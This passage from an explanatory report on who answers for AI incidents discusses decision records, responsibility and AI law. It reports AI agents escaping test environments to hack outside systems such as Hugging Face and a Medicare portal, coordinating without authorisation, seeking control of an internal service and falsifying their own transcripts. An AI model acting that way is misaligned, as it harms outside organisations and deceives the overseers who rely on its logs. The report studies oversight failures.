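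The on-call staff also risk being blamed because they are the easiest people to picture, as happened to the safety driver in Tempe. They did not choose the tasks, switch off the monitoring or approve the restart. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to publish their names, but it could have protected junior employees and still stated which post had the authority to stop the run. State prosecutors may eventually learn more, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

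### OpenAI's plan for the next warning

OpenAI promised better isolation and monitoring, and changes to how its staff handle warnings. It is expanding its existing incident plan with a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. The protocol will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, how they should respond at each level of severity, and which teams must take part. It will also clarify who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties or approve a restart.

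Each of these changes matches a gap in the timeline. OpenAI lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible trigger, so the on-call staff who found the message board on 27 June would have had to report it upwards. On 5 July, specialists in model behaviour would have joined the security staff, and one of them might have asked why the agents were seeking control of the service. Before 7 July, someone with a recognised decision right would have had to approve the restart, and an investigator would now know whom to ask.

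OpenAI described most of this as work in progress. It has not published the severity levels or the roles that will have the right to make each decision. Escalation triggers also depend on the person who classifies the event. If an engineer can still label an unauthorised contact "minor", her report may go no further under the new protocol than it did under the old one.

The company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its board have a role in reviewing the remedies. OpenAI does not mention either in its account of the decisions before 19 July, so it is unclear whether anyone told them about the 5 July compromise. Two days after it published the plan, OpenAI restarted its large training run without saying who had approved it. The new decision rights may already have been in force, but outsiders could not see any difference.

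### Telling the government

A second case tests the promise to clarify who notifies affected parties. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents also gained access to an online portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not tell the government until 10 September.

OpenAI therefore waited at least ten days to notify Medicare, compared with less than a day for Hugging Face. The circumstances were different because Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and the two companies needed each other's evidence to understand it. OpenAI may have wanted to confirm what its agents had done at Medicare before it alarmed a government agency. That would justify some delay, but the agency could have used the time to look for damage and check whether anyone else had found the same way in.

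The last ten days all came after 26 August, when OpenAI promised clearer rules for these notifications. An investigator would want to know the exact date in August when staff recognised what had happened, who they told, and whether anyone decided to wait. Everyone may have assumed someone else was drafting the message. If so, the failure was that nobody assigned the task, and setting a deadline would help more than punishing whoever finally sent it.

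### Anthropic searches its own transcripts

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed a case in which its models hacked real systems during testing.

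Someone at Anthropic decided to search the transcripts, and the company published the results even though they were embarrassing. But the search implies that the company's ordinary monitoring had missed these incidents or that nobody had recognised them. Such events are easy to miss. If each of the first three incidents appeared in only one transcript, a reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of the 141,000 would have had about a 3 per cent chance of seeing any of them (1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03).

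Responsibility is also divided differently here, because an outside company provided the test environment. Anthropic's staff could have assumed that the supplier had blocked internet access, and the supplier could have assumed that Anthropic would check this before running a model there. The engineers in Widder and Nafus's study made similar assumptions. To find out who should have checked, an investigator would start with the contract between the two companies and the messages their engineers exchanged while setting up the tests.

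## What a decision record must contain, including when AI agents do the work

OpenAI's account of July 2026 says when its evaluations restarted but doesn't identify who decided to restart them. The company had logs and transcripts of what its agents did in those weeks. An investigator would also need a decision record, which is a dated account of who decided what, on what evidence, despite which objections, and how the decision could be reversed.

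### What ordinary records leave out

A system log is a list of events that a computer writes automatically, such as the start of a job at 9:02. It is good evidence of when an evaluation restarted and whose account restarted it. But the owner of the account may have been following an instruction, and the log won't show who gave it or whether anyone objected.

Version history records each change, or commit, that engineers save to shared code, along with its author, the time and usually a short message. An investigator can see who edited a network setting and when, but a message like "fix config" doesn't show whether the author knew that the setting had been allowing agents to escape.

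A model card is a short document about a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, in a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a paper on safety systems for small language models, points out that model cards don't capture individual decisions while a model is in use. The paper's system saves a "decision trace" whenever it decides how to handle a request or whether to release an answer. The trace includes the policy, the evidence and the outcome, even when the system lets the request through. After the hospital attack, an investigator would most want to see the decisions that let requests through.

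Software teams explain important design choices in architecture decision records. Each record gives the context, the decision, its consequences and its status, such as "accepted" or "superseded", and teams keep old records. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, considers this the closest practical format to a decision record, but notes that it has no place for the authority that made the decision, the limits of the result or how to challenge it. The format works for a team that can revisit its own choice, but less well for an approval that other teams will rely on.

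Other records trace where something came from. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a common format for these records. It has three basic elements.

| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A physical or digital thing | A model version, a test report |
| Activity | Something that happens over time and uses or produces entities | An evaluation |
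| Agent | A person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity | The evaluation engineer |

PROV links these elements into a graph. In the earlier example, the evaluation used the model and generated a report, and the engineer was associated with the evaluation. The manager's summary was derived from the report, the safeguards plan from the summary, and the release memo from the plan. An investigator could follow these links from the memo's claim of low risk back to the engineer's ten attempts.

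However, the links would look the same whether the manager had kept the engineer's doubts or removed them, because "derived from" only means that one document drew on another. A PROV agent can also be software, so being listed as an agent does not make something answerable. But PROV has a link for one agent acting on behalf of another, which helps when an engineer hands work to a program.

Safety cases contain the reasoning that these other records mostly lack. Kroll and colleagues note that a developer can also use one to assign people to make, challenge, settle and revise each claim. But a safety case doesn't record the decision it supports, and two executives could read the same case and decide differently.

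In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce a safety case before a frontier training run continues. The timing is sensible because, in the earlier example with delays, a pause near the start prevented the most harm. Someone would still have to accept the case, and a separate record would have to show who accepted it and how they assessed its weak points.

### A name, an objection and a way back

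Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record with five parts: the source of the evidence, any earlier objections and who raised them, who made the decision, whether anyone could still halt or reverse it, and the eventual outcome. The company has to write the first four before anyone acts on the decision.

The challenge has to come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead. The record shows whether the decider accepted the challenge, overrode it or ignored it. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary that names the decider but not the challenger, so that a junior employee could object safely. The company could withhold other details only if it stated why and for how long.

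The record also has to name someone senior enough to make the decision. If an executive makes the choice and a junior manager signs, the company has recorded the wrong person.

This kind of record is easy to imitate. A company could write down an objection after the launch, when it could no longer change anything, to make it look as if dissent had been considered. The record therefore needs to show when each objection was made. A company could also appoint an official critic whom nobody takes seriously. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which assigned devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent was not authentic.

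The proposal works better for open disagreement than for doubts that fade gradually. Nobody overruled the engineer who made ten attempts, so the release record might truthfully show no challenge. It would help more if the company also recorded the earlier decision to treat the model as low-risk, the kind of upstream decision that Rosenbacke and colleagues want to cover. They concede that the theories behind their proposals don't establish that the proposals will work, and disclose that three of the four work on tools for decision review.

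### Whether a stranger could use the record

Brandes starts instead from the problem that people read too much into words such as "accepted" or "released". An executive may approve a model for a limited test, and six months later a sales manager may treat the approval as proof that the model is safe.

In this proposal, a decision record is sufficient if it is true and if a stranger, with no help beyond the record and its cited sources, could explain the reasons for the decision, tell how far to rely on it, repeat the reasoning, and challenge it. If part of the reasoning can't be repeated, the record must state which part and why.

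Ten questions follow from these four uses, and the worked example below answers all of them. Brandes tests each question by imagining a record that leaves it unanswered and asking whether a reader could still use the record in all four ways. If the record omits the rule the decider applied, for instance, a reader can't repeat the reasoning.

A program can check whether a record has the right fields and no obvious contradictions, but only a reader can judge whether the answers are specific enough to use. Checking whether they are true requires evidence from outside the record. A record can be sufficient even if the decision was bad, and it should then help a reader find the mistake.

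To see how much a program could check, Brandes took three invented records and made 164 versions with one fault each. A basic format check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section, but accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record in which all 19 answer fields were blank. Three further checks looked for missing details, empty answers and contradictions, such as evidence dated after the decision. Together the four checks caught every fault, which is unsurprising because Brandes designed both the faults and the checks.

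Brandes changed a dissenting vote to agreement in one record, and the record still passed all four checks. Someone could have found the falsehood only by comparing the record with a log that the decider hadn't written.

Real records often omitted the reasons for a decision. Online platforms in the European Union must explain why they restrict content, and Brandes examined 25 of these explanations from a public database. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, though the form has a field for it. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model graded the explanations before Brandes checked the grades. Still, an AI company that adds a compulsory "objections" field to its release form should expect the entry to be "none" very often.

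### Whether the decision maker understood

A record could be true and complete but signed by someone who didn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this will become more common as companies hurry and use AI to write their safety documents. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but an AI-written case may look just as coherent when no human understands the system.

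One proposal calls for two documents. In the first, the Understanding Basis, experts extend the safety case. They ask whether its argument is coherent and rests on trustworthy evidence, which of its simplifications are "true enough" for this decision, and where it conflicts with outside sources. They also check whether the case is suspiciously neat, for example because someone smoothed over a colleague's dissent or drew the system's boundary too narrowly.

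The decision maker writes the second document, a Personal Understanding Statement. In it, she claims to understand four things well enough to decide: the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why she faces this decision rather than an alternative. Not understanding the last would undermine the other three. For example, an executive may understand perfectly how to release a model to the public but never have considered releasing it to fifty testers instead.

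For each of the four, she must show that she can trace the reasoning, explain it in her own words, challenge it, predict what would change if some evidence were weaker, and say how she would revise the reasoning. Suggested tests include defending the case without AI help and responding to a plausible but flawed argument written by AI.

The decision-maker doesn't have to understand everything. She can rely on an expert if she marks where she does so and explains why she trusts the expert. She also lists what she doesn't understand and whether her decision depends on it. If she needs only a test's result, it may not matter that she doesn't know how the test works. If her decision does depend on something she doesn't understand, she has to learn it, justify relying on someone else, or not decide.

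The process starts with a named decision and a person accountable for it. The experts prepare their document, the decision maker writes hers, and the two sides revise both documents. Finally, they judge her understanding to be sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

A team of four tried this method for twelve weeks on an invented robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They found serious objections to relying on an existing safety case for the model, so they changed the company's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. This suggests that the method can improve a decision before anyone makes it. The team designed tests of the decision maker's understanding but did not run them, so there is no evidence yet that the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a safety case from one who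 has rehearsed it.

### Resuming a paused evaluation

Suppose an AI company pauses an evaluation of a model's ability to break into networks because one of the agents being tested contacted an outside computer. Four days later, the staff want to resume. The table combines the three proposals into one invented record. The first ten rows answer Brandes's questions. The rows on objections, stopping and the outcome come from Rosenbacke and colleagues, and the row on what the decision maker doesn't understand comes from Barrett and colleagues.

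| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did someone propose? | Sam Orde, evaluation engineer, asked to resume all 400 runs of the intrusion evaluation |
| Why was the answer not obvious? | Engineers had blocked the agent's route out but did not know why it had left |
| What was the evidence? | Dev Mistry's report on the network repair, and transcripts of 12 earlier runs |
| Who decided, and when? | Ines Duarte, head of evaluations, at 4:20 p.m. on 9 March |
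| Under which rule? | Pause rule, section 4: resume only if engineers have closed the known route and someone can stop the runs |
| What did she approve, and for how long? | 40 runs without an internet connection, ending on 13 March |
| What does the approval not establish? | That the model is safe to test with internet access, or to release |
| What must stay true? | The test network stays disconnected, and someone watches every run |
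| Could someone else repeat the reasoning? | Yes, except for Duarte's judgement that 12 transcripts were enough |
| How can someone challenge it? | By asking Ruth Amis, head of security, who can overrule Duarte |
| Who objected beforehand? | Joan Tully, a specialist in model behaviour, at 2:10 p.m. She wanted staff to read all 400 earlier transcripts first |
| How did Duarte answer? | She would not wait a week, but cut the restart from 400 runs to 40 |
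| Can anyone stop or undo it? | The person on watch can stop every run within a minute, and tested this on 9 March. Nobody can undo contact with an outside computer |
| What does Duarte not understand? | Why the agent left the network. Her decision would depend on this if the network were connected |
| What happened? (added 14 March) | On 11 March an agent tried the blocked route again. The person on watch stopped all the runs, and Duarte kept them stopped |

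Now suppose the same people settle the matter in a chat channel. Mistry posts that he has fixed the network. Tully replies that she would feel better if someone read the rest of the transcripts. Duarte writes that this would take ages and that they should probably start small. Orde asks whether he can go ahead, and a colleague from another team adds a thumbs-up. The runs start the next morning.

An investigator can establish from the thread that Mistry reported a repair, that Tully was uneasy and that nobody told Orde to wait. The thread doesn't show whether Duarte approved the restart or only gave an opinion, or whether Orde took the thumbs-up as permission. Only the record shows which rule applied, what evidence Duarte relied on, who could have overruled her, and that she knew she didn't understand the agent's behaviour.

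The record also has usable limits, unlike the thread. If Orde had launched 400 runs with internet access, the record would prove that he had exceeded his permission. With only the thread, he could reply that 400 was small compared with last month.

The company should keep the thread as well. An investigator needs outside evidence to check whether Duarte's record is true, and she didn't write all of the thread. If she falsely recorded that Tully had agreed with her, the thread would contradict her record.

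### Who owns an agent's choices

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company measured this itself, using its own models to rate the work. Even if the true figure is half as large, agents are making many choices that engineers used to make.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up the training environments, and the agent removes a slow check that keeps programs off the internet. On the York researchers' account, the agent caused the change but cannot be to blame for it. The engineer may be responsible for not telling the agent which checks to keep, her colleague for approving the change without noticing the missing check, and their manager for letting agents edit network checks at all.

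*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) sets the rule that the person who directs an agent's work is the author of everything it produces, and that a different person has to review it. The researchers, from Idaho National Laboratory, developed the rule while agents helped them write two test cases for a program that simulates how radioactive tritium moves through materials. In one of the test cases, the agent left a term out of an equation, and only human review and testing revealed the mistake.

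This rule ensures there is always someone to ask. It is less fair to an engineer who directs fifty agents and can't read everything they write. She could easily become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures she had little control over. Whoever gave her that workload should answer for making real review impossible.

Agents can also outlast the reason for creating them. An engineer might set one up to run every night, then move to another team while it keeps running. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to keep a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, no more permissions than the purpose needs, and an expiry date. Mistry's entry might allow an agent to read test logs until 30 April to sort failed runs by cause, but not to start runs or change the network. After that date the agent stops unless someone renews it.

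In one survey, 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so its figures are best read as rough. A register of agents makes someone answerable for each agent's existence and limits. An investigator also needs a log to find out what the agent did within those limits. The log should come from the system that monitored the agent, because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts in July.

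Such logs can be far too long to read, so an investigator might use an AI model to summarise them. When Bhave and colleagues tried this, the summaries "abbreviated or obscured" the agents' actual decision-making in notable ways. They observed this while writing the two test cases and didn't measure how often it happened. The finding is worrying because an investigator may care most about the moment when an agent chose one option over another.

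Bhave and colleagues suggest instructing the agent to preserve important decisions in its summary. But they also found that agents neglected written instructions during long sessions, so it seems safer to keep the full log and use the summary only to find the right place in it. A small program can save the log automatically with every commit. To reduce storage, Bhave and colleagues would compress or simplify older logs. That could remove evidence an investigator needs, because staff may discover an incident months later. The law may also require a company to keep some records for longer.

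### Calculating each party's share

Good records might allow investigators to calculate who was responsible for what an agent did. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution as

Pr(harm given what happened) − Pr(harm without that party's relevant decisions).

Suppose an agent had a 0.30 chance of attacking an outside computer. The chance would have been 0.03 if the network team had blocked the agent's access, and zero if the manager had not approved the run. The network team's contribution is therefore 0.27 and the manager's is 0.30. A supplier's faulty tool may also have contributed, but a party bears no responsibility if a reasonably informed person in its position could not have foreseen the harm. A company can't avoid responsibility by keeping poor records, because the test includes what it should have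 known.

Each party's share is proportional to its contribution, and whatever remains goes to the institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation. The shares add up to 1, unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores. Hu and colleagues then divide responsibility by party, harm and dimension in a three-way table they call a responsibility tensor. The dimensions include law, ethics and professional standards. Weights for the dimensions are used to combine each party's entries into an overall share, and these weights should be recorded in advance.

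The formula does not determine how much responsibility belongs to institutions, so someone still has to decide that. The contributions of 0.27 and 0.30 fix only the ratio between the network team's share and the manager's. The two could bear 0.27 and 0.30, leaving 0.43 for institutions, or about 0.47 and 0.53, leaving nothing for institutions. Both splits satisfy the definition.

Hu and colleagues also tested programs that read the beginning of an agent's run and estimate whether it will fail. These did much better than chance on four sets of tasks. In one example, a poorly aimed search a quarter of the way through a web task was a warning sign. The researchers attribute the bad search to the developer of the agent's search tool, who had failed to set limits. The program found the search, but people judged whose fault it was. The researchers accept that nobody can observe a causal contribution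 directly, though investigators might approximate one by replaying a run with one thing changed. For now, their scheme is more useful as a list of evidence to preserve, including who controlled each component and what they could have foreseen, than as a way to calculate blame.

### Cost, caution and scapegoats

If a record takes half an hour to write, recording twenty contested decisions a month takes ten hours, which a company can easily manage. Recording 2,000 routine choices by agents in the same way would take 1,000 hours. Brandes would keep full records only for decisions that were not already settled, and leave the rest to ordinary logs. Someone then has to decide what counts as settled, and an engineer can still keep an incident out of the full records by labeling it "minor".

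In response to the complaint about cost, Hu and colleagues argue that distrust, not record-keeping, holds back the use of AI agents. They cite self-driving cars, which were adopted sooner in cities that emphasised safety and transparency. Even if this is right, it doesn't help a small developer that can't afford the same systems as OpenAI.

People who expect a hostile reader may write defensively. A reviewer could list thirty vague risks so that nobody can accuse her of missing one, or refuse every difficult request. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge the process instead of the outcome, but admit that this only reduces the problem. Specific questions, such as how many transcripts the reviewer read, may also help because they are harder to answer vaguely.

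Staff may also write or alter records after the decision. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Requiring the decider to finish the record within 24 hours only partly protects against this, because someone can enter a false time. It would be better to send a copy immediately to someone the decider doesn't control, and to add corrections without deleting the original.

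Finally, a name on a record gives people someone to blame. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations with unusually good safety records that investigate failures to improve the system, without treating individual blame as the main remedy. These organisations also assign accountability for decisions clearly, so clear accountability is compatible with not relying on blame. A company can ask Duarte to explain the restart without assuming that she did wrong, and the record may well show that her decision was reasonable.

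But it could also protect the people above her. If an executive had told Duarte in a corridor to finish the evaluation by Friday, the invented record would name only her, because it has no question about pressure. A company that wants to avoid scapegoats should let the person who signs also record the instructions and deadlines others gave her.

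## What the law requires to be recorded, and what courts can bring out

In the invented example, Ines Duarte's company chose to record why it restarted a paused evaluation. A real company might keep no such record, or might refuse to show one to anyone. Legislators can require companies to record certain things and to decide who is responsible for them. Prosecutors and courts can also demand documents, including ones that no law required.

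### Europe's files and logs

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed record-keeping rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must write technical documentation that explains the main design choices and includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must keep this documentation for ten years and the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The provider must also have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, and must normally report a serious incident within 15 days.

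An investigator could ask whoever signed a test report why ten attempts were enough. But most of these duties do not apply yet. Mahale (2026) explains in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that in July 2026 the EU postponed the documentation and logging rules for systems like this from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. People affected by such systems have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, so for sixteen months a company may have to give someone an explanation without being required to keep the records that would support it.

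Even a complete log may not show which step of an AI agent's work caused the result. In Mahale's four-step example, an agent looks something up, later acts on what it found, and takes two other steps that have no effect. An investigator can test a step by replaying the run with that step changed and scoring how much the result changes. If the replay uses new random choices for the later steps, one of the useless steps gets the same score as the lookup that decided the outcome. If the replay reuses the original random choices, both useless steps score zero, but so does the lookup in about one run in ten. Mahale therefore wants logs to include the random choices, and warns against ruling out a component as a cause because of a single zero. Nobody has tested this scheme on a working commercial system.

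Separate rules for general-purpose AI have applied to frontier models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

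Companies that follow the code must assign four jobs: overseeing risk at board level, managing it day to day, supporting and monitoring the managers, and checking independently that the risk management works. They must also keep track of their key decisions about risk and be able to explain them to the EU's AI Office. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a decision record, but the company can choose how much detail to write down, and the public has no right to read it.

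### Models that never go on sale

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins only when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI attributes most of the July intrusion to an internal research model that it never released, so the duty may not have covered that model.

The text of the Act largely supports this reading, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But a company can't always avoid the rules by keeping a model in-house. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as on the market if its internal use is essential to a product the company sells. That probably includes a model that runs part of a service for customers, but not one used only in security tests.

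The guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main pretraining run, so if OpenAI later sold a version of the research model, it could not ignore risks that had appeared during development. If some of the July agents ran on models already on sale, the reporting duty might apply to their part in the attack. The claim of a gap is therefore probably right about the research model alone. An investigator could settle whether it holds for the whole incident only by knowing which models took part and how they were related to OpenAI's products.

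### What American states require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company governs itself and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't require the company to name the person who makes these decisions. A company that removes sensitive passages from the published version of a document must keep the full text for five years.

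Developers must also follow their own frameworks, so breaking a promise made in one can break the law, with a penalty of up to 1 million dollars. If California's attorney general challenged OpenAI's 28 August restart of its large training run, the two sides might spend months arguing about which document OpenAI was legally required to follow. The halt rule is in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI wrote a separate document to meet its legal requirements.

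SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company who could deal with it. Once an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That would help decide between the two explanations of OpenAI's dismissals in October. But the law's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. The law might therefore protect Tomek Korbak's warnings inside OpenAI more than his conversations with METR, which OpenAI reportedly gave as the reason for dismissing him.

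New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under California's SB 53. The version legislators first passed, in June 2025, required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance and to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Unlike SB 53, the Act has no whistleblower section, though New York's general labour law gives employees some protection. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on checking by requiring audits from 2028.

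Appointing a compliance officer would not necessarily help the hospital find out who approved the release. That officer may make sure the right documents exist without having any say in what the company builds.

### A voluntary accord and several bills

In September 2026 six chief executives, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely concerned with measures such as internal and external safety audits. Such an agreement can take effect long before Congress passes a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But no court can enforce the accord, and a company could withdraw if acting on an auditor's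 findings became expensive.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Large developers would have to test their models, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and admit registered outside evaluators. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. A model whose misuse led one hospital to cancel surgeries would be unlikely to meet that standard.

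The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended this by arguing that a national standard should be stronger and broader than what individual states can achieve. He added that states would keep their whistleblower laws and their rules on liability, and that some members of Congress won't support a bill that leaves state laws untouched. The blogger thezvi, who reports this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had always said should come first. The reply has some force, because a company that gives up California's rules in exchange for weaker ones has reduced what outsiders can learn about its decisions.

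Political opinion on overriding state AI laws has moved quickly. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. The draft's sponsors introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, none would override stronger state laws.

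The details of record-keeping may matter more for establishing responsibility than the power to block a model. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticises the July version of the FRONTIER Act for requiring neither records made at the time of each decision nor truly independent verification. Without such records, an auditor who arrives a year later has to rely on what people remember.

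Some members of Congress want to make individuals responsible. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework in which executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes another proposal, which would create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Quarterly certification gives executives a reason to ask questions, but it resembles the hierarchical answer that Thompson rejected. The criminal penalties could apply to an engineer who switched off a filter but not to the manager who told her that the evaluation required it.

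Crowell & Moring also mention two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. If a company had to pay for the hospital's losses, its managers would have a reason to consider them when deciding whether to pause a project. The main argument against liability is that it could make people write less down. An engineer who knows that a plaintiff may read her doubts could decide to raise them only in person.

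### Named managers in British banks

Since March 2016, Britain has attached duties to named people in banking. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. This led to the Senior Managers Regime, which now also covers insurers and most other financial firms.

Regulators must approve a senior manager before she starts work. Her firm gives them a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she is in charge of, and a map showing how all the senior managers' responsibilities fit together. If nobody is responsible for an important area, the gap should be visible before anything goes wrong. At an AI company, such a statement might include "approves restarting evaluations after a security incident".

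If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can take action against a manager by proving three things:

- the firm committed the breach;
- she was responsible for the activity in which it happened;
- she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Legislators planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but reversed this burden of proof before it took effect. The regulators say they judge a manager by what she knew or should have known at the time, how she delegated work, and whether she checked on it afterwards.

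For a restart like the one on 7 July, the test would not make a manager liable just because agents later attacked another company. She would have to say whether she had asked why the earlier agents had taken control of an internal service. If she had asked, and a competent specialist had given her a confident but wrong answer, she might well have taken reasonable steps.

One banking case is unusually similar to a model release. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many people couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, 81,620 pounds. A supplier had assured TSB that it was ready, and the regulator decided that Abarca had not done enough to check that assurance. The bank had already paid 48.65 million pounds, so the regulators held both the organisation and an individual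 responsible.

The evidence that the regime improves behaviour is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and nobody could observe how people would have behaved without the regime. Regulators have fined few senior managers under it, perhaps because managers have become more careful or because cases against them are hard to prove. Firms have also complained about cost and slow approvals, and in 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's burden.

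Copying the banking approach for AI would be difficult because a bank regulator starts from detailed rules and long experience of what competent managers do. Only a few companies run AI evaluations, so it is less clear what steps a reasonable head of evaluations would take before restarting a test. Legislators could still adopt the statement of responsibilities first, since a company can write one before anyone has settled the standard of care.

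### The demands on OpenAI's records

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or give evidence. Before anyone sent one about the Hugging Face attack, fifteen states told OpenAI to keep its records (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, 4 August). It was sensible to do this first, because a subpoena can't recover a message that someone has already deleted.

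Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena on 24 August for the company's safety protocols, its records of model behaviour and an account of the damage, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. The request could cover the ticket from 27 June and any approval of the restart.

*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight". "Complete" looks too strong for this allegation, since OpenAI's own timeline includes a monitoring tool that worked and staff who responded to it. The investigation concerns whether OpenAI broke consumer protection law, which prosecutors could determine without establishing who allowed the evaluations to resume. They also don't have to publish everything they collect.

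On 14 October the attorneys general of eight other states filed separate lawsuits over different conduct, accusing OpenAI of various illegal activities. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states use the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The lawsuits therefore should not be counted as eight independent confirmations of the facts.

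### A lawsuit that ended without an answer

*Musk v. OpenAI* shows that a case can bring out evidence even when the court doesn't decide the main question. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, claimed that its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese account of the case, explains that the jurors stopped there, following the instructions on their form, so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Claims about competition remained, and in August both sides were still filing documents while a mediator tried to settle the whole case.

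The lawsuit had already forced Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, to answer questions under oath. In October 2025 Musk's lawyers asked him about the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He testified that its screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. The memo therefore depended heavily on one colleague. Without the lawsuit, outsiders might never have learned where the evidence for one of the company's most important decisions came from.

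His testimony doesn't establish whether the accusations were true. Lawyers also ask witnesses the questions they think will help their own side, and a lawyer for Musk had little reason to ask about the ordinary safety decisions in between.

### Three versions of a rule

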